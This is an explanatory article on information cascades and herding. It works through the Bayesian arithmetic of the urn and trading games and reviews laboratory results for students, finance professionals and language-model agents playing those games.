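# Information-cascade and herding experiments with language-model agents

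## The urn game and the choice a Bayesian player would make

In an information cascade, a person makes the same choice regardless of their own private information, because the choices of the people before them outweigh it. Economists used this idea in two 1992 papers to explain how people can crowd into the same restaurants, fashions and investments, sometimes the wrong ones, even though each person reasons well. Economists then studied cascades in laboratory experiments, and more recently researchers have begun running the same experiments with large language models (the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) as the players. A model receives a clue of known accuracy, sees what earlier players chose, and then makes its own choice.

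Some researchers report that models ignore other players' choices, while others report that models follow the crowd more readily than people do. Judging either claim requires comparing the models' choices with those of a player who weighed all the evidence correctly. In the simplest of these games, played with two urns and a few coloured balls, anyone can work out by hand what that player would choose.

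### The game in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the standard version of the urn game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn holds two red balls and one blue, and another holds two blue and one red (the colours vary between descriptions of the game). The experimenter picks one of the urns at random, with equal chances, and does not reveal which. Players then take turns privately seeing one ball drawn from that urn and announcing to everyone which urn they think it is. Each ball goes back in the urn before the next draw.

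The ball is the player's private signal, a clue about the true state that only that player sees. Its accuracy, q, is the probability that it points to the true state. Here q is 2/3 because two of the three balls in the urn are the majority colour. The public history is the sequence of guesses announced so far. Later players see these guesses but not the signals behind them.

Anderson and Holt ran the game in groups of six, for fifteen rounds, and paid two dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Because a correct guess earned two dollars however many other players made it, the payment removed the ordinary reasons for going along with a group. In 56 rounds the earlier guesses leaned far enough to one side for a cascade to be possible, and cascades formed in 41 of them, or 73%. So players often disregarded their own draw when the earlier guesses outweighed it. Peres, Rácz and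 colleagues (2018) note in *How fragile are information cascades?* that players who departed from the rational choice often acted mainly or solely on their own draw.

### Agreement without a cascade

Herding means ignoring the private signal to do what most earlier players did. For example, a player herds by guessing red after drawing blue and hearing two earlier players guess red.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) says that a cascade occurs when a player's action does not depend on their private signal. A player can therefore be in a cascade even when their guess matches their signal. For example, a player who hears two guesses of red, draws red and guesses red is in a cascade if they would also have guessed red after drawing blue.

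It follows that a row of identical guesses does not establish a cascade. Imagine six players who never listen to each other and simply announce the colour they drew. At q = 2/3 all six will draw the majority colour with probability (2/3)⁶ and all six the minority colour with probability (1/3)⁶, which together come to about 9%. In roughly one round out of eleven this group is unanimous, and nobody in it has used anybody else's guess. An experimenter who wants to find cascades therefore has to look at the players whose ball contradicted the history, or else put the same player through the same turn with both colours. (The latter is awkward with people, who remember, and easy with a language model.)

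The literature uses "herd" and "cascade" loosely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), uses "herd" for any run in which everybody acts alike from some point on. Such a run can go on forever without a cascade. If signals vary in strength and very strong ones occasionally occur, each player in a long run of identical choices might still have chosen differently after a strong enough contrary signal, but none received one.

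### The arithmetic at q = 2/3

A Bayesian player updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is quickest to apply using odds. Before anybody draws, the odds on the red-majority urn are 1:1. Drawing a red ball is twice as likely from that urn as from the other (2/3 against 1/3), so a red ball multiplies the odds by q/(1−q) = 2, and a blue ball halves them.

The first player's only evidence is the ball they draw. A red ball makes the odds 2:1 in favor of red, so the player guesses red. Everyone can now infer the ball's color from the guess.

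The next player combines that inference with a second ball. If it is also red, the odds are 4:1 and the player guesses red. If it is blue, the two balls cancel out and the odds return to 1:1. Suppose for now that a tied player guesses the color of their own ball. Later players can then infer the second ball from the second guess, just as they can infer the first ball from the first guess.

Now a third player hears "red, red" and draws blue. The odds are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or 2:1 in favour of the red-majority urn. Guessing red therefore wins two times out of three, and guessing blue wins once. With Anderson and Holt's payoffs, the expected earnings are $1.33 for guessing red and $0.67 for guessing blue. If the ball had been red, the odds would have been 8:1. Red is the best guess whichever colour the player draws, so the third player is in a cascade.

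The same calculation is easier to follow in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two states' probabilities, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. Each red ball contributes ln 2, about +0.69, and each blue ball contributes −0.69. For the third player, the total is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = +0.69. Bikhchandani and colleagues state the general rule in their 2021 survey. A player adds the log odds from the history to the log odds from the private signal and chooses according to the sign of the total. A cascade begins once the log odds from the history are too large for any private signal to cancel. In the urn game, a lead of two revealed balls contributes 1.39 and a single private ball can offset only 0.69, so a lead of two is enough.

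A player can therefore count earlier guesses instead of calculating odds. If the guesses are level, the player guesses the colour of their own ball. If one colour leads by one, a ball of the other colour produces a tie. If one colour leads by two, the player guesses that colour whichever ball they draw. When all the players have equally accurate signals, this rule does not depend on q, because a lower q weakens the evidence from earlier guesses and from the player's own ball in the same proportion. A lead of two therefore triggers a cascade at q = 0.55 just as it does at q = 0.95.

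### What a tied player does

The rule for breaking ties changes most of the numbers that follow. Peres and colleagues have the tied player follow the ball, as above, while Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) had the player toss a fair coin.

If players toss a coin when the odds are even, a second guess of red is weaker evidence, since the player may have drawn blue and tossed. After a first guess of red, the second player guesses red with probability 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 5/6 if the red-majority urn is in use, and 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3 if the other urn is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5/4, compared with 2 for a guess that fully reveals the draw. A third player who draws blue faces odds of 2 × 5/4 × ½ = 5/4 in favor of the red-majority urn. Red is still the better guess, at about 56%, but the expected gain from following the earlier guesses falls from 67 cents to 22 cents.

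The general ratio is (1+q)/(2−q), which exceeds 1 whenever q is above one half, so the third player follows two matching guesses under either rule. Tossing a coin doesn't lower a tied player's chance of guessing correctly, but it makes the guess less informative about that player's ball for everyone who follows. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues concludes that a second player who overrates their own signal, and so always sticks to it in a tie, improves the average decision of everyone from the third player on.

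### How often the cascade is wrong

In a wrong cascade, players converge on the choice that does not match the true state. If players follow their own signal when the evidence is tied, deriving the probability of a wrong cascade takes three lines.

Take the players in pairs, starting from a level history. Both members of a pair reveal their balls. With probability q² both balls are right and a correct cascade starts. With probability (1−q)² both are wrong and a wrong cascade starts. With probability 2q(1−q) they differ, the history is level again and the next pair is in the position of the first. If W is the chance of ending in a wrong cascade, then

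W = (1−q)² + 2q(1−q)W, and so W = (1−q)² / (q² + (1−q)²).

At q = 2/3 this is (1/9)/(5/9), or 20%. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2016) gives the same figure for the three-ball urn and compares it with the one third of players who would guess wrongly if everybody decided alone. For the coin-toss rule, the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the probability of a correct cascade in a long enough line of players as q(q+1)/(2(1−q+q²)). The probability of a wrong cascade is one minus that.

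| Signal accuracy q | Wrong guess when deciding alone | Wrong cascade, tied players follow their signal | Wrong cascade, tied players toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 40% | 43% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 31% | 37% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 6% | 14% |

Learning from others helps on average, but how much depends heavily on the tie rule. At q = 2/3, it cuts the eventual error rate by about 13 percentage points when players facing a tie follow their own ball, and by about 5 when they toss a coin. With weak signals, it hardly helps under either rule.

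Cascades also start quickly. If tied players follow their own signal, the probability that no cascade has started after an even number n of players is (2q(1−q)) raised to the power n/2. For six players at q = 2/3, that is about 9%. If tied players toss a coin instead, it drops to about 1%, because a player whose ball contradicts the first guess may still repeat that guess.

### Why information stops accumulating

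The 20% follows from the odds inside a cascade. When a red cascade begins, the public history is equivalent to a lead of two red balls, which gives red odds of 4:1, or a probability of 80%. The third player then guesses red whichever color they draw. Because that guess is equally likely under both urns, it leaves the odds unchanged. Every later player is in the same position, so even after a hundred red guesses the public evidence is still worth only two balls.

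Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) compare this game with one in which the players show each other the balls, and find that the two run identically until a cascade would start. After that, a player who sees the balls may still guess against their own, but the others see that ball too, and a long enough run of contrary balls eventually changes everyone's guess. With 101 visible balls at q = 2/3, the majority colour is wrong less than once in a thousand rounds. When only guesses are visible, the outcome depends on the order of the first few draws: two reds followed by two blues end in a red cascade, while the same four balls in reverse order end in a blue one.

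*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion puts the chance that A is better at 51%, and each person also has a private signal, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal for B cancels the first person's signal for A, which leaves the 51% in favour of A, so the second person also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A with either signal, so the third learns nothing new from that choice, and all hundred end up in A. If the second person had gone to B, the third would have followed, and so would everybody else. Banerjee calls this effect a "herd externality", because a player who joins the crowd makes the best choice available but deprives everyone behind of a piece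 of evidence. In his model, the group may do better if the first few players can't see anybody else's choice.

Banerjee's paper and that of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch appeared within months of each other, and Peres and colleagues describe them as independent and concurrent. Their models differ. Banerjee's formal model, unlike his restaurant example, has a continuous range of options, exactly one of which has a payoff, and some of his players receive no signal. The urn game is based more directly on the other paper, which also gave more attention to what can end a cascade.

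A small amount of new public information can undo a cascade, because the cascade rests on about two balls' worth of evidence however many players have joined. Suppose that after fifty guesses of red the experimenter draws one ball in full view and it is blue. The odds in favor of red fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A player who now draws blue is at 1:1 and follows the ball, so the guesses carry information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues state a stronger result, that a public signal weaker than any one player's private signal can be enough. This result depends on their assumption that tied players toss a coin. The cascade then begins at odds of only 2.5:1 when q = 2/3, and any opposing public signal that is more than about 56% accurate will make the next player's ball count. If tied players follow their own signal instead, the public signal has to be as accurate as a private one.

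Players with more accurate private signals can also break a cascade, as can players who ignore the history. Peres and colleagues study a line of players in which each has some chance of being a "revealer", who simply announces their private signal. The players know how common revealers are, but not who they are. Most revealers' signals are correct, so revealers contradict a wrong cascade more often than a correct one. At q = 2/3, dissenting guesses are twice as common when the cascade is wrong, and later Bayesian players can learn from that difference. If the chance that the player at position t is a revealer falls in proportion to 1/t, the chance of a wrong guess also falls towards zero in proportion to 1/t.

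### What the benchmark assumes, and how players can miss it

The Bayesian benchmark is the best choice given the private signal, the public history and stated assumptions about how earlier players chose. Those assumptions can change which guess is best. Suppose the first five players all guess red at q = 2/3. If they were Bayesians who followed their own ball when tied, only the first two guesses carry information, and the odds favor red by 4:1. If all five just announced the ball they drew, the odds favor red by 32:1. Now suppose the sixth player gets a stronger signal, 90% accurate, that favors blue by 9:1. The best guess is blue under the first assumption, at odds of 9:4, and red under the second, at 32:9.

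Histories that should never have occurred are awkward too. After "red, red" a Bayesian third player guesses red with either ball, so what should a fourth make of "red, red, blue"? The 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues has later players carry on as if the deviant had made the expected choice, which leaves the fourth player in a cascade. It seems at least as natural to conclude that the third player drew blue and went with it, and then a fourth player with a blue ball is tied. Real players, human or otherwise, produce histories of this kind all the time, and an experimenter who scores them has to pick a reading. (In the trading version of the game the price adds a further complication, because it already reflects earlier choices.)

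A player can depart from the Bayesian benchmark by following others too soon, giving up the private signal before the history outweighs it. The plain urn game gives players few chances to make this mistake. A player who draws blue after a single guess of red has equal evidence for each color, and so loses nothing by guessing red. The mistake occurs when earlier guesses are evenly split and the player copies the latest one against their own draw, or when a player with the 90% signal counts five guesses by Bayesians as five separate draws.

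A player can also follow too late, still guessing blue after drawing a blue ball against a lead of two for the other color, because they give the history too little weight. Or a player can ignore the history and always announce their own ball, as Peres and colleagues' revealers do. At q = 2/3, such a player is wrong in a third of all rounds, however many others have already guessed. Both players give the same answer against a lead of two, so an experimenter has to lengthen the lead to see whether the player eventually follows it, perhaps after four or five matching guesses.

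## The trading game, in which the price already reflects earlier choices

The urn game has a fixed reward for a correct guess, but in a market each purchase tends to push the price up, so anyone who joins a crowd of buyers late pays more for the same asset. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that this price adjustment prevents herding as long as traders' private information is only about whether some event has raised or lowered the asset's value. If there is also uncertainty in the market about whether any event has happened, herding can be profitable.

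Cipriani and Guarino tested the first of these predictions on students in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005). They then tested both predictions on people who traded or managed money for a living, in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2009). Hansen and Lee later gave the same game to language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), and they call its three versions Treatments I, II and III.

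### The market

The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders move one at a time. Each sees all earlier trades and receives a private signal, either good (pointing to 100) or bad (pointing to 0), that is correct with probability q = 0.70. The trader can buy or sell one unit at the posted price, or do nothing. A buyer earns the value minus the price, a seller earns the price minus the value, and a trader who does nothing earns nothing. The best choice is therefore to buy if the trader's estimate of the value is above the price and to sell if it is below.

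A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of every trade, posts the price. The market maker has no private signal and sets the price equal to the expected value given the trades so far. Since the asset is worth 0 or 100, that is 100 times the probability that it is worth 100. (Real dealers charge buyers more than they pay sellers, which covers their losses to people who know more than they do. Cipriani and Guarino left this spread out to keep the game simple, so their market maker loses money on average.)

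### Treatment I: everyone knows there has been an event

In Treatment I every trader has a signal, and the market maker knows this. If the first trader buys, the market maker infers a good signal, which multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and raises the price from 50 to 70. A second buy makes the odds 49:9 and the price 100 × 49/58 = 84.48.

Now the third trader receives a bad signal. The odds fall to 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, so the trader expects the asset to be worth 70 on average. In the urn game, the trader would follow the first two players because 100 is still the more likely value. Here the price is already 84.48, so the trader does better by selling, for an expected gain of 14.48. With a good signal, the estimate would be 92.70, and the trader should buy.

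The log odds show why this holds after any history. A player in the urn game compares the total evidence with zero, while a trader in Treatment I compares it with the price, which already contains the evidence from the history. The trader's estimate therefore differs from the price only by the private signal, worth +0.85 or −0.85. A good signal always puts the estimate above the price and a bad one below it, even after twenty buys in a row. No cascade can start, and the market maker learns something from every trade.

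### Treatment II: the market maker doesn't know whether there has been an event

With event uncertainty, an event happens with probability ρ = 0.15. If none happens, the asset is worth 50 and everyone trades at random, buying, selling or abstaining with probability one third each. If an event does happen, the asset is worth 0 or 100 as before, and each trader has a signal with probability μ = 0.95 and otherwise trades at random.

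The market maker therefore gives any one trader only a ρμ = 0.1425 chance of knowing anything. Hansen and Lee write the probability of a buy as

P(buy | value 100) = 0.7ρμ + (1 − ρμ)/3

P(buy | value 0) = 0.3ρμ + (1 − ρμ)/3

These come to 0.3856 and 0.3286, so a buy multiplies the market maker's odds by about 1.17. Two buys multiply them by 1.38, and the price rises only to about 57.9. (Setting ρ and μ to 1 gives back Treatment I, with 0.7, 0.3 and a ratio of 7/3.)

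A trader who receives a signal also learns that there has been an event, because signals arrive only when there has been one. This trader therefore sets ρ to 1 and treats each earlier trade as 95% likely to have come from someone with a signal. The two probabilities become 0.6817 and 0.3017, so each earlier buy multiplies the odds by 2.26. After two buys the odds are 5.11. A bad signal cuts them to 5.11 × 3/7 = 2.19, which gives the trader an estimate of about 68.6. The asset costs 57.9, so buying against the signal has an expected gain of nearly 11, and selling has an expected loss of the same size.

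Herding is profitable here because the market maker reacts too cautiously to earlier trades, so the price moves less than the estimate of a trader who knows there has been an event. Contrarian trades, which go against both the private signal and most earlier trades, are never profitable. For example, after more buys than sells, the informed trader's estimate is already above the price, and a good signal raises that estimate further, so selling would be unprofitable.

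Hansen and Lee's price formula is a simplification because it holds the chance of an event at 15% throughout. A run of buys is evidence of an event, since random traders would have produced more of a mixture. A market maker who took this into account would post about 60.3 after two buys. A third trader with a bad signal would value the asset at 68.6, well above that price, so the third trader should buy whichever signal they have. That buy is no evidence of whether the event was good or bad, but it is 97% likely if there has been an event and only 33% likely if there has not, so the price would jump to about 68.9. A fourth trader with a bad signal still values the asset at 68.6, slightly below the new price, and should sell.

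Hansen and Lee note that herding in Treatment II is temporary, because the market maker gradually becomes convinced that there has been an event. Under their formulas, however, the herd never ends. The price they compute rises more slowly, and the trader's estimate keeps climbing with every buy, as though the herding buyers were still acting on their signals. They may therefore have overcounted the occasions on which herding would have been profitable.

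Avery and Zemsky found that herding under event uncertainty need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made during a herd. They had to add uncertainty about the quality of traders' information to produce serious short-run mispricing. Treatment II has no such uncertainty, so it is a poor model of a bubble and instead tests whether traders can recognise a profitable reason to herd.

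### Treatment III: the price never moves

In Treatment III the price stays at 50 whatever traders do. Everyone has a signal, as in Treatment I. This is the urn game with q = 0.70 instead of 2/3, so a cascade starts once the trade imbalance (earlier buys minus earlier sells) reaches two in either direction. After two buys, a trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70 and should buy, because the price is still 50.

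Unlike in the urn game, a trader whose evidence is tied may abstain. Abstaining after a single buy reveals a bad signal as clearly as selling does, so Cipriani and Guarino counted it as a sale when calculating the imbalance that theory requires.

The table follows a trader with a bad signal through all three treatments, using Hansen and Lee's formulas.

| Earlier trades | Treatment I | Treatment II | Treatment III |
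|---|---|---|---|
| None | price 50, estimate 30: sell | price 50, estimate 30: sell | price 50, estimate 30: sell |
| One buy | price 70, estimate 50: sell | price 54.0, estimate 49.2: sell | price 50, estimate 50: no difference |
| Two buys | price 84.5, estimate 70: sell | price 57.9, estimate 68.6: buy | price 50, estimate 70: buy |

### What students did

Cipriani and Guarino recruited 216 undergraduates in New York and London. In most sessions, twelve of them took turns trading. Each drew a coloured chip from a bag as a signal and announced a trade aloud, and somebody wrote the trades and prices on a blackboard. Each session had ten rounds, and the researchers left out the first three as practice.

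With the price fixed at 50, there were 58 occasions on which the trade imbalance had reached two and the next student's signal pointed the other way. Students herded on 52% of them, abstained on 26% and followed their own signal on 22%. (Anderson and Holt's 73% is not comparable because it counts rounds in which a cascade formed.) Cipriani and Guarino checked whether the students who did not herd might have had good reason to distrust the earlier trades. They estimated how often students made mistakes and found that herding was still the better choice on 93% of these occasions, so the students herded less than they should have.

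When the price moved as in Treatment I, herding fell to 12% of 66 such occasions. In a control version, Cipriani and Guarino hid the earlier trades and showed only the current price, and students still traded against their signal on 24% of the corresponding occasions, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the 12% may therefore have had little to do with students copying other people's trades.

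Students also showed two other habits that the theory rules out. The first was abstaining. In Treatment I a signal always gives the trader an expected profit, yet students abstained in 22% of decisions, and more often as the price approached 0 or 100. Cipriani and Guarino suggest that the size of the possible loss put them off, but this fits part of the data badly. Students abstained on 42% of the occasions when their signal contradicted a lead of two or more, and on 18% of those when it agreed. After two buys, a student whose signal disagrees should sell at 84.48 and can lose at most about 16, while one whose signal agrees should buy and can lose all 84.48. Students therefore abstained more often when they had less to lose, which looks more like indecision in the face of conflicting evidence.

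The second habit was contrarian trading. In 132 cases a student's signal agreed with an imbalance of at least two, and in 19% of them the student traded against both, for example by selling after a run of buys despite a good signal. Nobody did this when the price was fixed.

Some of this contrarian trading may have been sensible. The market maker assumed that every buyer had a good signal, but some did not, so the price was too high after several buys. After two buys, a trader with a good signal should sell only if a typical buy was right less than about 60% of the time, rather than the 70% the market maker assumed. After four buys, that threshold rises to about 65%, because the market maker has made the same overestimate four times. This fits the analysis by Cipriani and Guarino, who could justify contrarian trades at large imbalances but not at small ones. They could not justify herding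 in Treatment I at any imbalance.

### What finance professionals did

For the 2009 experiment, Cipriani and Guarino recruited 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London and divided them into groups of eight. Before any signal was drawn, each participant said what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A computer then picked one of the eight, drew a signal and carried out the matching instruction. The others saw the trade but not the signal, the price changed, and the group repeated the procedure until all eight had traded. Having both answers shows whether a participant is using the signal, even when the signal drawn agrees with the crowd.

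Each pair of answers falls into one of the categories below. "Partial signal-following" means acting on one signal and abstaining on the other. Making the same trade with either signal counts as herding or contrarian, depending on the trade imbalance. Hansen and Lee (2026) give these percentages in a later draft of their paper.

| Decision | With a good signal and a bad one, the trader would ... | Treatment I | Treatment II |
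|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-following | buy, sell | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Partial signal-following | buy, abstain; or abstain, sell | 19.6% | 20.1% |
| Same trade with either signal | buy, buy; or sell, sell | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| – herding | trade with the majority | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| – contrarian | trade against the majority | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| – undetermined | trade when earlier buys and sells are level | 5.2% | 3.4% |
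| No trade | abstain, abstain | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Error | sell, buy | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Hansen and Lee call signal-following "rational" in both treatments. That fits Treatment I, where following the signal is always best. In Treatment II, however, the label also covers a trader who sells on a bad signal after two buys, even though that trader gives up money by selling. The rise from 45.7% to 50.9% is therefore not evidence that the professionals chose better in Treatment II.

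The three indented rows are less certain than the others. Cipriani and Guarino reported herding and contrarian trading separately for each size of imbalance but not how often each imbalance occurred, so Hansen and Lee simulated the missing frequencies to estimate overall rates. They put contrarian trading in Treatment II at 2.4%, but *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* says in its abstract that it disappeared altogether. The abstract is the better source because Cipriani and Guarino had the actual trades. In both accounts, herding was rare in Treatment I and rose in Treatment II by less than the theory predicts.

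When the price moved, the professionals followed their signals about as often as the students did. Counted one at a time, about 65% of the professionals' answers in Treatment I follow the signal, 22% abstain and 13% go against it. The students' figures are the same to the nearest percentage point. The professionals' rate looks lower at first because a professional had to give two answers consistent with the signal to count as following it, while a student needed only one. The professionals also had more money at stake, since selling on a bad signal at 84.48 had an expected gain of almost £5 for a professional and about 22 cents for a student. Neither experience nor higher stakes seems to have made much difference to how often people used their signals.

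Contrarian trading may have faded in Treatment II because the price stayed close to 50. A trader who ignores the history and relies only on the signal values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In Treatment I, this trader sells with either signal once buys outnumber sells by two, because the price of 84.48 is above both estimates, and so looks like a contrarian. In Treatment II, the price does not pass 70 until buys outnumber sells by six, so the same trader nearly always looks like a signal-follower. Ignoring the history can therefore produce different decisions in the two treatments, so it is risky to infer how a player thinks from either treatment alone. The order of play may also have mattered, because every group played Treatment I first, and the fall in errors from 3.4% to 0.5% could be due to practice.

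Hansen and Lee calculate that herding would have been the most profitable choice in 39.5% of the professionals' decisions in Treatment II. They estimate that the professionals herded profitably in 4.1% of decisions, or about one opportunity in ten. Even if all the decisions in the "same trade" row (12%) had been profitable herding, the professionals would have missed more than two thirds of their opportunities. The students in the fixed-price game took about half of theirs. The reason to herd may be easier to see when the price is fixed. In Treatment II, a trader has to notice that the market maker doesn't know an event has occurred, and then work out how far the price has fallen behind.

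## The finding that models follow their own signal and ignore the history

Hansen and Lee, who both work for the US Federal Reserve, make the strongest case that language models act on their private signals and hardly use other players' choices. They published a draft in September 2025 and a revision in March 2026 that added some caveats but kept the main results for the models. They gave the trading game to four models, and none herded in the standard version, even when herding would have paid more than following the signal.

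### Eight copies of one model

The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. All date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind current models. Claude 3.7 used extended thinking, which means it wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering. The other three answered directly.

In each session, eight copies of one model replaced the eight finance professionals in Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 experiment. As in that experiment, every participant answered for both possible signals in each of eight rounds, and a computer carried out one participant's trade per round. Hansen and Lee ran four sessions per model in each treatment, which gives 256 pairs of answers (8 participants × 8 rounds × 4 sessions).

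Those 256 pairs are weaker evidence than 256 independent observations would be. All eight copies in a round see the same earlier trades, so each model faced only 32 situations per treatment, and in four of those (the first rounds) nobody had traded yet. Claude 3.7's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 256, so some of its answers must be missing, and the paper doesn't explain why.

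A language model retains nothing between requests, so from the second round on, Hansen and Lee gave each copy a prompt listing the trades so far, its own earlier answers and its reasons for them. The instructions were close to those the professionals had read. Hansen and Lee first had Claude 3.5 read them and ask questions, which they used to clarify the wording. They left out the practice rounds and ran the treatments separately.

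### What the models chose

The table shows the share of decisions in each category already used for the professionals. The professionals' contrarian figure is the estimate described earlier.

| | Treatment I: signal-following | Treatment I: partial signal-following | Treatment I: contrarian | Treatment II: signal-following | Treatment III: signal-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 11% | 18% | 100% | 99% |
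| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 45% | 18% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38% | 61% | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| Average of the models | 61% | 29% | 9% | 97% | over 99% |
| Finance professionals | 46% | 20% | 9% | 51% | – |

On average, the models followed their signals more often than the professionals did, by 15 percentage points in Treatment I and 46 in Treatment II. No model made the error of selling on a good signal and buying on a bad one.

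The four models varied widely in Treatment I, though. Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed the signal in both answers of a pair less often than the professionals did. They were slightly ahead only when answers are counted individually, with 69% of each model's answers following the signal, compared with 65% of the professionals' and 80% for all four models together. Part of the gap between models and people also comes from abstention rather than herding, since the professionals abstained on both signals in 12% of their Treatment I decisions and the models almost never did.

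The models still did not herd when Hansen and Lee changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest setting, signal-following in Treatment II fell to 88%, but the models abstained on one signal instead of herding. They also did not herd in Treatment II when sessions were lengthened from eight rounds to twenty, which left more time for a long run of buys or sells to build up. In a larger run with ten sessions, the models herded in 0.3% of Treatment II decisions, although herding was the best choice in 66% of them.

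### Valuing the asset from the signal alone

In Treatment I, the models' main mistakes were abstaining on one of the signals and trading against the majority on both signals. The same error in valuing the asset can produce either mistake.

An agent that ignores the history values the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, whatever the price. After two buys, when the price is 84.48, it therefore sells whichever signal it gets, which counts as a contrarian trade.

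After two sells the price is 15.52, below both values, and the same agent buys with either signal. Hansen and Lee quote a copy that did so. It argued that the asset was worth 30 with a bad signal, so that buying at 15.52 "remains profitable". In fact a bad signal at that price makes the asset worth about 7. (The trades they list for this case, one buy, one abstention and four sells, should have brought the price down to 7.30, so either the list or the price is wrong. The copy's mistake is the same at either price.)

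After a single buy, the price is exactly 70. An agent that values the asset at 70 with a good signal sees nothing to gain by buying and may abstain, though it still sells on a bad signal. A single sell has the opposite effect. In one session the price stood at 30 in the fourth round, and all the Claude 3.5 copies abstained on a bad signal. One of them explained that the expected value of 30 matched the price. The copies should have sold, because a bad signal at a price of 30 makes the asset worth only 15.52. (The paper says that they should have bought, which must be a slip.)

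This error also limits how far the price can move. If all eight copies value the asset at 70 or 30 and abstain when that value equals the price, the price never leaves the range from 30 to 70, and no contrarian trade can arise. At a price of 70, a copy with a good signal abstains, which leaves the price unchanged, and a copy with a bad signal sells, which returns it to 50. The reverse happens at 30. Over eight rounds, about 34% of decisions should on average be signal-following and 66% partial signal-following. Nova Pro's figures were 38% and 61%, with no contrarian trades, which is a close match for only 32 situations. The Claude models' contrarian trades were possible only after some copy had traded when its value equaled the price, pushing the price past 70 or 30.

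The same error fits the results of the other treatments. In those, the price seldom or never leaves that range, so an agent that values the asset at 70 or 30 follows its signal almost every time. The rise in signal-following from 61% to 97% and then to over 99% therefore doesn't mean that the models reasoned better.

Llama 3 is the exception. At least one of its Treatment I sessions reached a price of 84.48, where an agent using 70 and 30 would sell on either signal, but Llama 3 made contrarian trades in only 2% of its decisions. It seems to have bought on good news and sold on bad news regardless of the price, which is the best policy in Treatment I after any history.

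### The missed chances to herd

Ignoring the history costs money in Treatment II, where the price lags behind the evidence. Averaged over the four models, herding was the best choice in 37% of decisions there, but the models did not herd in any of them.

A slide from Hansen and Lee's June 2026 talk shows Claude 3.7 missing one. The first six rounds had gone buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy, buy, so buys led by three. (Claude 3.7 never abstained with a signal in Treatment II, so the "no trade" presumably came from one of the 5% of traders who act at random.) Each net buy multiplies the market maker's odds by 1.1735, so a lead of three gives odds of 1.616 and a price of 61.77.

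A trader with a signal multiplies the odds by 2.26 for each buy in the lead, which comes to about 11.5. A good signal then raises the odds to 26.9, making the asset worth 96, while a bad signal lowers them to 4.9, making it worth 83. Both values are far above the price, so the trader should buy with either signal.

Claude 3.7 wrote that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. It therefore chose to sell on the bad signal, calculating an expected profit of 31.77, when the true expectation was a loss of about 21. It correctly chose to buy on the good signal, but calculated an expected profit of 8.23 when the true figure was about 35.

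The formulas may overstate how often herding was profitable for the professionals, because they count buys made during a herd as if those buys revealed signals. This matters much less for the models, which didn't herd. Nearly all their trades did reveal a signal, so an agent would have been right to count each one at full weight.

The 37% figure is still rough. Hansen and Lee fixed the random draws so that every model would face the same asset values, signals and order of traders. Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 all followed their signals in every Treatment II decision, so they should have produced identical histories. Yet the share of decisions in which herding was best ranged from 22% for Llama 3 to 47% for Claude 3.5. Something random must have differed between the runs, perhaps the trades of uninformed traders.

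These opportunities may also have been hard for a model to spot. The prompt printed in the paper gives neither the 15% chance of an event nor the 95% chance that a trader has a signal. It says that the market maker will set prices as if it were probably dealing with "noise traders" (people who trade at random), but doesn't define the term. A careful reader can work out from the rest of the instructions that every participant who trades gets a signal, which means the price moves too little. On that assumption, the asset in the example is worth 84 with a bad signal, so the missing numbers make almost no difference. But a reader who takes the sentence about noise traders as a fact about the other participants will think the price is about right and follow the signal.

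Treatment III has a more serious problem of this kind. Herding was the best choice in 38% of decisions, but again no model herded. Students playing a fixed-price game herded on about half of such occasions. However, according to the printed instructions, the market maker sets the price to the asset's expected value given the earlier trades, and there is no alternative wording for Treatment III. If the models received this text, a price still at 50 after two buys implied that the buys carried no information, so it was sensible for the models to follow their own signal.

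That leaves Treatment I as the best evidence that models neglect the history, because the statement about the price was true in that treatment. An agent only had to start from the price and adjust it for its own signal, without inferring anything from the earlier trades. This always leads to signal-following. Claude 3.7 departed from signal-following in 29% of decisions, Nova Pro in 62% and Claude 3.5 in 63%.

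### What the models' explanations show

Each answer came with an explanation of one or two sentences. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 answer a fixed set of questions about every explanation. It found that 99% of the explanations compared the price with an expected value. In every treatment, about 63% calculated that value from the signal alone. Only 17% of explanations in Treatment I, 10% in Treatment II and 24% in Treatment III took account of earlier trades or the market trend.

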